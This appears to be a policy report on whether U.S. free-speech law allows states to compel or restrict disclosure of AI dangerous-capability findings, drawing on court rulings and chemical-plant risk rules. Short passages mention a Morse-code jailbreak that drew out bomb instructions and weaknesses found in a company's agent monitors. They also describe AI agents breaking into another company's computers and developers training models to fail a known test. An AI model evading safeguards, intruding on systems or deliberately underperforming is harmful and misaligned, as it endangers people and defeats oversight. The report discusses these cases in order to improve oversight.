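Developers would rely heavily on two decisions from 2024, both about online content. In one, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Smith wrote for the Ninth Circuit on California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. If children were likely to use a business's online service, the Act required the business to write a report on the risks its handling of data posed to them. The report had to cover eight subjects, including whether the service's design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". The business then had to plan how to reduce each risk before children used the service, and give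 the reports to the state's Attorney General on request.

California argued that the reports were incidental to protecting children's data. The court disagreed because the main effect of this part of the Act was to make businesses speak, and the state could not protect that part by combining it with separate rules on conduct.

California also pointed out that the reports were confidential. The court answered that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government receives the speech, and cited a 2021 Supreme Court decision about disclosures that charities had to make to California. The court added that confidentiality reduced the burden on businesses but might make the reports less effective at informing the public.

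The court applied strict scrutiny because the requirement made businesses decide a controversial question and act as censors for the state. To assess the risk from harmful content, a business had to decide which content was harmful, and it then had to shield children from that content. The court held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional because California could instead have encouraged voluntary filters, educated parents and children, or relied on existing criminal laws.

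A group supporting California had argued that such assessments are common. Judge Smith responded by comparing the Act with another California privacy law, which requires businesses to report figures such as how many people ask them to delete personal data. He considered that duty very different because it was purely factual. His response suggests that a reporting requirement is not safe from a free speech challenge merely because many companies already produce that type of report.

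In the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), decided less than three weeks later, the owner of the social network X challenged AB 587. The law required social media companies to tell the Attorney General twice a year whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to describe their policies on each category and report how many posts they had flagged or removed under it.

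The lower court had applied the *Zauderer* rule and upheld the law. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the reports were not commercial speech because they revealed a company's opinions on politically contentious questions, such as whether a post about election fraud is misinformation. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the law required more disclosure than California needed. The court suggested that a company might, for instance, disclose whether it moderated certain categories of content without having to define them.

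The court blocked the counts of posts as well as the definitions because the counts used the same contested categories. An AI developer could make a similar argument about a test score if a state chose the category and the category's name implied a judgement that the developer rejected. SB 53 is less open to this objection because each company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

The court did not decide whether California could require companies to report the text of their terms of service and how they enforce them. It said that a company's existing policies might be commercial speech, but that its reasons for them are different. SB 53 requires large developers to publish both their risk framework and their reasons for any material change to it. Under the court's distinction, the duty to give reasons is easier to challenge than the duty to publish the framework.

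### Whether physical danger is different

*NetChoice* gives the government a way to distinguish reports on physical harm from reports on speech. Judge Smith wrote that a requirement to measure and disclose some other product risks "might not create a problem". The requirement in that case did create one, since businesses had to report the risk of children seeing disfavoured speech. His remark is cautious and does not bind later courts. But it fits the chemical rules well, because an engineer can assess whether a tank might release ammonia without judging which ideas people should read.

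The distinction is less clear for a language model because its output is text. A developer testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon must decide which answers would be dangerous if misused. A challenger could argue that this is another demand to label harmful content, and that the precautions in the developer's framework include blocking it.

California would have a good reply, because SB 53 addresses mass casualties and large-scale damage, not an idea's effect on its reader. The law also excludes risk from information already available elsewhere and does not order developers to block anything. These differences should matter in court. They are clearest for cyberattacks that a model carries out itself, because breaking into a computer is an act even when the model does it by writing code.

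### Climate reports and training data

On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit applied this body of law to two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), SB 253 requires companies with annual revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 would require companies with revenue above $500 million to report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. The judges divided 2–1, and National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) summarised the result:

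| Information required | How the court classified it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from the company's own sources and the energy it buys | Commercial speech: factual data relevant to investors | Requirement stays in force under intermediate scrutiny |
| Emissions from suppliers, customers and other third parties | Non-commercial speech: too loosely connected to the company's own business | Likely fails strict scrutiny |
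| Financial risks from climate change | Non-commercial speech: predictive, subjective and potentially ideological | Likely fails strict scrutiny |

The first reports on companies' own emissions were due the day after the decision. The ruling did not change that deadline, as WilmerHale advised companies in *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

EPA's worst-case release scenario is more like a report of a company's own emissions than a forecast of financial risk. It comes from a prescribed calculation that leaves out probability, so it is easier to defend as a factual disclosure.

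A dangerous-capability finding is harder to classify. The share of test runs in which a model attacked a simulated target measures the company's own product, but a judgement that the model creates a material risk of mass casualties is a prediction. A challenger could also compare misuse by criminals with a customer's emissions, because in both cases the company is reporting on what independent people do. California could reply that a capability is a feature of the model, whoever uses it. On this reasoning, developers would find it harder to challenge a duty to publish test results than a duty to predict the harm that might follow.

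Judge Bennett, who also sat on the *NetChoice* panel, would have blocked all of SB 253. In his view, information about a company's emissions does not become commercial merely because investors might find it useful. The losing parties had until 23 November to ask the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, unless the court extended the deadline, and they could also ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

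An AI transparency law, AB 2013, is already before the same court. It requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their models' training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025. Its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* asked a federal court in California to suspend enforcement. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that the company, now called SpaceXAI, also claims that the law destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague.

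Judge Jesus Bernal refused the request on 4 March 2026. He concluded that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because the summaries would help people compare AI models on the market. He was inclined to consider the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but chose intermediate scrutiny because the case was so different from *Zauderer*, which involved misleading advertising.

According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors, the order held that the law is likely constitutional. Sokhansanj and Arnold were more cautious, noting that Bernal thought it too early to decide whether the law asked for more than necessary and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Their reading is safer, since a judge can refuse to suspend a law simply because the challenger has not yet shown that it will probably win.

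xAI appealed. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, supports California. Transformer reported fears that a broad ruling for the company could threaten SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as well.

*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November and cited recent rulings in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But the climate ruling favoured California only in part. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

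A victory for California would help SB 53 but would not decide whether it survives. Unlike a training-data summary, which tells customers how a developer made a product, a dangerous-capability finding tells them that the product could help someone cause great harm. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be warier of compelled statements that cast a product as harmful, although no formal rule makes that distinction. The *NIFLA* passage on safety warnings supports the government here if a court accepts a new kind of warning as comparable to the old ones.

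### The government's records and other people's speech

The government has the most power to keep information secret when the information is in its own files. In *Los Angeles Police Department v. United Reporting Publishing Corp.* (1999), the Supreme Court considered a California law that let journalists and scholars obtain the addresses of people the police had arrested, but barred anyone from using those addresses to sell something. A company that supplied such data to lawyers and other businesses challenged the law as a whole. The Court rejected the challenge, reasoning that California was only regulating access to its own information and could have refused to release the addresses to anyone.

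The government has much less power over people who already have the information. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper printed the name of a rape victim that its reporter had copied from a report in the police press room. A Florida law forbade printing the name, and the victim won damages. The Supreme Court overturned the award. It noted that Florida could have kept the name out of the report, and held that the state could punish the publication of true, lawfully obtained information only if the punishment was narrowly tailored to an interest of the highest order.

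*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) extended similar protection to a radio host who broadcast a telephone call that someone else had recorded illegally. He had taken no part in the recording, and the call concerned a public dispute over teachers' pay.

The 1999 Act mostly applies where the government's position is stronger, because it restricts what covered persons may do with the government's copies and leaves reporters and facility owners free to publish. Covered persons include volunteers, who have a stronger claim than full-time EPA employees to speak as private citizens. But volunteers receive the scenarios for public work, and officials may still describe the facts in another form.

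The Act therefore offers little support for a law forbidding AI developers to publish their own dangerous-capability findings. A developer that tests its own model is closer to a facility owner than to an official, because it does not get the results from a government file. A ban on publication would restrict true speech on a matter of public concern because of its content, so the government would have to satisfy strict scrutiny. If the government sought a court order to stop publication in advance, it would also face the Supreme Court's strong presumption against such orders.

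The government might still be able to suppress some details. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court settled the question. The government could make a similar argument for suppressing a working method of making a pathogen more dangerous, but not for suppressing a statement that a model had crossed a developer's threshold, because such a statement contains no instructions for making anything.

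### Researchers who accept conditions

Researchers whom EPA approves under the 1999 Act are a harder case. They are private people who lawfully hold true information, as the newspaper in *Florida Star* did, yet the Act forbids them to circulate the scenarios. The government can answer that they had no right to see the scenarios and accepted the restriction to gain access.

*Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984) supports that answer. A religious group sued a newspaper, which could then use the lawsuit to obtain information about the group's donors and members. The Supreme Court let the trial judge forbid the newspaper to publish that information because the newspaper had access to it only through the court's procedures. The newspaper could still publish the same facts if it learned them from another source.

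A condition on access is easier to defend when it covers only the information the government supplied. A condition that bars researchers from posting the filed scenarios online serves the purpose for which Congress restricted them. If it also barred researchers from reporting that many of a state's ammonia tanks are near schools, it would suppress their own conclusions on a matter of public concern. Refusing access to researchers who had criticised EPA would be even harder to defend, because it would favour one viewpoint.

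The same reasoning would apply if a government agency gave approved researchers access to AI companies' test records. If a company gives an outside tester access under a private confidentiality agreement, the First Amendment is less likely to apply, because it restrains the government rather than private companies.

### SB 53 under the four-way division

SB 53 requires internal analysis only indirectly, by making large developers carry out the assessments that their published frameworks promise. This duty alone does not require them to show anyone the results. A court is more likely to treat this duty as regulation of conduct than to treat SB 53's reporting duties that way. However, *NetChoice* suggests that the state would still have to explain why it needs a private company to write down its views on a risk.

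The clearest example of confidential filing is the summary of internal-use risks that large developers send to the state. The courts treated emissions data and training-data summaries as commercial speech partly because investors or customers might use them. No customer will read a confidential summary, and it may concern a model that the company never sells. A court could therefore apply strict scrutiny to a private filing and only intermediate scrutiny to a public report.

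California might still win under strict scrutiny. Preventing mass casualties is a compelling interest, and requiring a summary that only officials with a need to know may read is a narrow way to serve it. The state would have to show that officials use the summaries, because unread summaries would not help prevent casualties.

The main publication duty is to release a transparency report with each new model. The report's basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, are the easiest to defend under the *Zauderer* rule. The summary of catastrophic-risk assessments is harder to defend because it can include predictions, but it concerns a specific product the developer is offering, which strengthens California's argument that it is commercial speech. Developers' right to redact details for security or trade secrecy also helps the state argue that the law goes no further than necessary.

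SB 53 does not forbid a developer from publishing a true finding about its own model. Its secrecy rules apply to government records, which the state has broad power to control under *United Reporting*. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection, so California could probably enforce that rule against a false safety claim in an advertisement. Enforcing it against an executive's speech on AI policy would be harder, because that speech may not be commercial. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would protect most honest mistakes.

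## How far the chemical model fits dangerous-capability findings

Writers on AI policy disagree about who should see a dangerous-capability finding, and about whether AI developers can learn from older industries how to produce one. They usually take their precedents from medicine, aviation, nuclear power or software security. The comparisons with the 1999 Act below are therefore this report's inferences from the chemical and AI records, not these writers' arguments.

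### Tiered reporting

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report to three groups: government, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society. All three would receive risk assessments, reports of incidents and near misses, and evidence of dangerous capabilities, but other developers would receive them only if they contributed reports of their own. Only government would learn how a company trains its models and what it plans to train next. The framework does not include reporting to the general public.

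Kolt and colleagues argue that officials cannot regulate a technology sensibly without information about it, and that developers can improve their precautions by learning from one another. They acknowledge that requiring companies to disclose test results may deter some from testing rigorously, and they suggest protecting companies from legal liability for what they report. EPA has a similar concern about requiring chemical plants to report why they declined a recommendation.

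The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, does include the public. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which dates from March 2025, sorts the information from tests of biological capabilities like this:

- Public: the research question, an outline of the method, the background of any human participants, the main findings and the study's limitations
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers: detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and full descriptions of who might misuse the model and how
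- Private: specific ways to exploit a model, training data and private test sets

Under this scheme, information reaches a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will neither help someone cause harm nor draw attention to the possibility. A test result can also change the tier. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk. If a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, some experts want it to publish more, so that outsiders can check the claim.

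The more dangerous a model is, the less the public could therefore learn about it. There is a security reason for this, but it also leaves a company with worrying findings less to explain. The 1999 Act avoids the problem by restricting the same sections of every plan, whether a release could reach fifty people or a million.

The case for tiers rests on what each reader can do with the information. A company's engineers can change the model, but they need the transcripts to see what went wrong. An official deciding whether to ask for more tests needs the method and the results. A member of the public judging whether the company deserves trust may need only a good summary.

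Support for tiered disclosure extends beyond the industry. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four tiers of disclosure and a procedure for deciding what is too hazardous to publish. Such a procedure matters because a company that decides alone what to withhold can mistake embarrassing findings for dangerous ones.

### Wider publication

Earthjustice, Chernila and Pacenza argue that restricting information about chemical plants keeps residents ignorant without any demonstrated gain in security. The people who want AI developers to publish more rely on other evidence, so neither group makes the combined argument. That argument is still serious, because a rule that hides a hazard from everyone shields the company from criticism, whether or not it stops an attacker.

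*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting how AI models perform on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. For example, a developer should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a capability, whether it chose those scores beforehand, how many questions it asked, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. The paper cites Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured troubling data about its drug Vioxx for five years, and calls for outside scrutiny of AI companies' safety claims before something similar happens.

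They let a developer leave out a hazardous detail if the developer gives it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in the public report. This is better than only redacting the detail because someone outside the company has seen it.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with such institutes, and argues that fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. Private sharing can also depend on the company's goodwill. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer's framework under which the company decides what its reports to government contain and makes no commitment to publish evaluation reports.

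*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which concerns training data, recounts an argument that disclosure rules may be easy to adopt yet give consumers no protection they can use. This objection is stronger for AI than for chemicals. A resident who learns that ammonia could reach her house can plan to close the windows, but she can do little with a model's score on a biology test. She would benefit mainly through experts and reporters who can judge whether the test was sound.

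### Doubts about the comparison

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that established methods of industrial risk assessment have limited use for frontier AI. Those methods assume that engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. The team studying the ammonia tank could do that because a tank has known contents and a limited number of pipes and valves. A general-purpose model can perform a very wide range of tasks, and its errors may not look like errors.

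Jackson and colleagues also point out that nobody can check a forecast of an AI catastrophe against past catastrophes, the way an insurer can check a flood model against flood records. Scores from existing tests do not translate directly into real-world risk, because the tests simplify or leave out attackers who adapt and the many steps between a model's answer and any harm. Participants in a workshop of 22 experts suggested that many current methods may produce only a lower bound on the danger.

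Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which different people see different amounts of the analysis, despite their doubts about how to analyse the hazard. They therefore still see some use for the chemical model in AI policy, even though there might seem to be little point in sorting results among audiences if the results mean so little.

Others are also more hopeful about the analysis. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that developers can apply risk-management tools from other industries to general-purpose AI, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds similar optimism in work on domestic safety regulation. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied an established hazard-analysis method to three AI case studies and produced a guideline for adapting it. This shows that such an analysis is possible, but not that it would catch the most important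 dangers.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

A worst-case release scenario helps an attacker choose a target. The entries that most worried the Department of Justice, such as distance and population, do not explain how to breach a tank. A biological finding is sensitive because the test questions and the model's best answers could teach a method. The statement that a model helps novices does not identify a target. EPA may post the wind speed used in the warehouse's scenario but not the 2-mile result, whereas an AI developer can usually publish the result but may have to withhold part of the method.

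This difference shrinks when a dangerous model is easy to obtain, because an attacker can then learn from the finding which tool to use. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators not to single out models that readily produce harmful information and have weak safeguards. It would still name a model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help reduce the danger.

Chemical harm is also local, so the law can give residents wider access to the scenarios for nearby plants. An attack planned with an AI model could happen anywhere, so nobody has a stronger claim to the finding because of where they live. Access would have to depend on people's jobs, and the nearest equivalent to neighbours are those who could act on a warning, such as hospital computer security teams and public health laboratory staff.

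EPA prescribes most of the assumptions in a worst-case scenario, so a reader who knows the rules can interpret the warehouse's 2-mile figure. AI developers share no such calculation. The EU code of practice calls for state-of-the-art risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues note that it does not define the term and that experts disagree on what qualifies. Even a published test can change from one company to the next. For its o3 model, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in a test of laboratory protocols with open-ended ones. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but readers cannot follow them unless the company documents them. Readers therefore learn less from a short summary about a model than from one about a tank, which is a good reason to publish more of the method.

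A regulator could prescribe one standard test for dangerous AI capabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that the nuclear industry analyzes thousands of scenarios probabilistically and separately analyzes a deliberately limited set. EPA's worst-case scenario is closer to the second approach. But a developer that knew the questions on a standard AI test in advance could train a model to fail them. EPA's calculation does not have this weakness, because a plant cannot shorten its worst-case distance by studying the lookup table.

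The five-year review cycle for chemical facilities would be much too slow for AI. Attack and defence practices change from month to month, according to Jackson and colleagues, so most risk models describe a single moment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability. It cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system's release.

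The danger can grow even if the model stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, may gain new capabilities when someone combines them with specialised biological tools. Evaluators who test the agents and tools separately could miss these capabilities. OSHA's rule on management of change is a better precedent here than the five-year review, because it requires a review whenever there is a relevant change. But unlike a plant operator, who controls the plant's equipment, a developer may not know that a customer has connected its model to a new tool.

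Outsiders can repeat EPA's calculation if they know how much ammonia the warehouse stores, but they usually cannot repeat a capability test. The test questions may be private, and the company may have tested a version of the model without the safeguards that customers get. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed report may not make replication possible.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives an example of why an evaluator may need to read the developer's standing instructions to a model. If the model fails to answer a dangerous question, it may lack the ability, or the instructions may have blocked the answer. An evaluator who cannot read the instructions may not be able to tell which.

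Independent checking may be rare in AI safety research. Navaie examined ten papers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and found none that cited an outside replication, audit or attack test of its main claim. The sample was small and one person coded the papers, so the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Skilled people can work out worst-case distances for themselves, so withholding test questions may hinder attackers more than withholding those distances does. But it also leaves the public unable to check the result, so outside evaluators matter more for AI than approved researchers did for chemicals.

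Publication helps defenders in both fields, but timing matters more in AI. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that a US government coordinator collect reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to people who can prepare, giving them as much time as possible before the information becomes public. The idea is loosely based on software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw often tells the software's maker first. In one of the proposal's examples, officials and developers use a model's hacking ability to strengthen critical infrastructure before the model is released.

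The 1999 Act does not set a sequence in which officials learn of a hazard first and the public later. It hardly needs one, because a fire department gains little from learning about an ammonia tank a month before the residents do. A head start of a few weeks is most useful for defending against cyberattacks, because a software update takes less time to prepare than biological countermeasures. For a biological finding, officials would probably need to know much earlier, perhaps while the company was still testing.

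### An invented finding

Suppose a developer recruits 60 volunteers with no laboratory training and gives them a harmless exercise that stands in for a hazardous biological task. Half may use only the Internet, and the other half may also use the developer's new model with its safeguards off. Four of the 30 volunteers without the model succeed, compared with 15 of the 30 with it. The developer decided before the trial that doubling the success rate would count as substantial help, so it concludes that the model substantially helps novices.

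The table suggests who should see each part of this finding:

| Part | Audience | Reason | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Public | It contains no instructions, and people need it to judge the company's precautions | Whether a trial like this can support it |
| Threshold | Public | Without it, "substantially" could mean anything | Who should set it |
| Test design | Public outline; full protocol for officials and outside evaluators | The outline lets readers judge the trial; the protocol could identify the hazardous task | How much detail the outline should give |
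| Scores | Public totals; results for each step for officials and outside evaluators | Results for each step would show which obstacles the model removes | Whether to publish totals once a model crosses a threshold |
| Test items | One redacted example for the public; the rest for officials and outside evaluators | The full set could show a novice what to ask | How much of the example to redact |
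| Transcripts | Developer's staff; officials and outside evaluators may read them on the premises | A successful answer could be a usable set of instructions | Who checks that the summary matches them |

Supporters of tiers and of wider publication disagree mainly about the middle of the table. The Frontier Model Forum would keep the detailed methods of a volunteer trial private or share them only within trusted networks. Kolt and colleagues would send the method and results to government, participating developers and independent experts. McCaslin and colleagues want the public to see enough to judge how rigorous a test was, though their full criteria are for benchmarks and their guidance on trials with people is only preliminary.

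The model multiplied the success rate by 3.75, but the groups were so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure runs from about 1.4 to 10. The true effect could therefore be less than the doubling that the company chose as its threshold. Readers need the four totals to work this out, and a "high risk" rating alone is not enough. The company should publish the totals even when the results are bad, because they would not help anybody carry out the task.

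Jackson and colleagues' doubts apply to the top row instead. The volunteers completed a stand-in exercise under controlled conditions, and a real attacker would face other obstacles. The company should therefore publish both what it measured and what it infers. It should also give the date and the exact version of the model, because readers might otherwise apply the finding to a later version that behaves differently.

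Publishing a threshold is less contentious than choosing one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold for biology. A shared threshold would make findings easier to compare, but companies that agree on one among themselves have an interest in setting it high.

### What to take from the 1999 Act

The public summary is worth copying, but the chemical rules largely let the company decide how much detail to include. An AI rule could instead require a few entries, such as the threshold, the date the company chose it, the number of people or questions in the test, and the total scores.

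Publishing a summary does not ensure that anyone reads it. The Act's public meetings drew few people, but EPA and the Department of Justice said companies had more success when they took the information to places people already went, such as a shopping mall. For an AI finding, the equivalent might be briefing hospitals and software companies through the security bulletins they already read.

Congress was also right to require an assessment of both the risks and the benefits before the government settled the rules, but the two assessments covered different things. Congress asked how much posting the scenarios on the Internet would add to the risk of crime, and what incentives public disclosure in general would create to prevent accidents. An official could not simply weigh one answer against the other, because a paper copy in a library would provide some of the benefit without the particular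 risk of posting. Congress also did not ask whether informed residents would be better prepared. For an AI finding, the government should ask about the risks and all the benefits of releasing the same item to the same audience. The answer will probably be different for the total scores than for the transcripts.

Giving researchers access is a good idea, but the Act made that access too narrow. It barred approved researchers from circulating "any portion" of the restricted information. An AI evaluator under the same rule might hesitate to publish even a critical conclusion. The Act had a similar effect on many local officials.

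*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better design. Independent evaluators would work inside a company with access like an employee's and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. California's law instead lets the company explain its own redactions.

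Early trials suggest that the approach can work if outside investigators get real access. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to test the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Later that year, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's computers. The investigators could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

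The expiry clause is worth adapting rather than copying, because it put pressure on officials only until they issued the rules, which they did in time to stop the restrictions lapsing. The Act required the President to re-evaluate the rules only once, within six years of its enactment, and to explain any decision to leave them unchanged. The rules have not changed since 2000, so the re-evaluation, if it took place, had no effect on them.

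An AI rule could put a date on each restriction and make the company or agency justify any extension. The Frontier Model Forum suggests something like this for a model's specific vulnerabilities, which evaluators might share more widely after a fix or a set period such as 12 months. Automatic publication at the deadline would be reasonable for scores and outlines of methods, but reckless for transcripts that contain working biological instructions, because these could remain dangerous for decades and an official might miss the date. The deadline for those transcripts should trigger an independent review instead.

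Federal reading rooms are a poor way to inform the public. They get few visitors, and a reading room for AI test results would probably get few as well. Anything safe enough for an anonymous member of the public to read and copy by hand is probably safe enough to put online. But a supervised room at the developer's office could suit a small team of evaluators who need to read raw transcripts, since they would be there for weeks and know what to look for.
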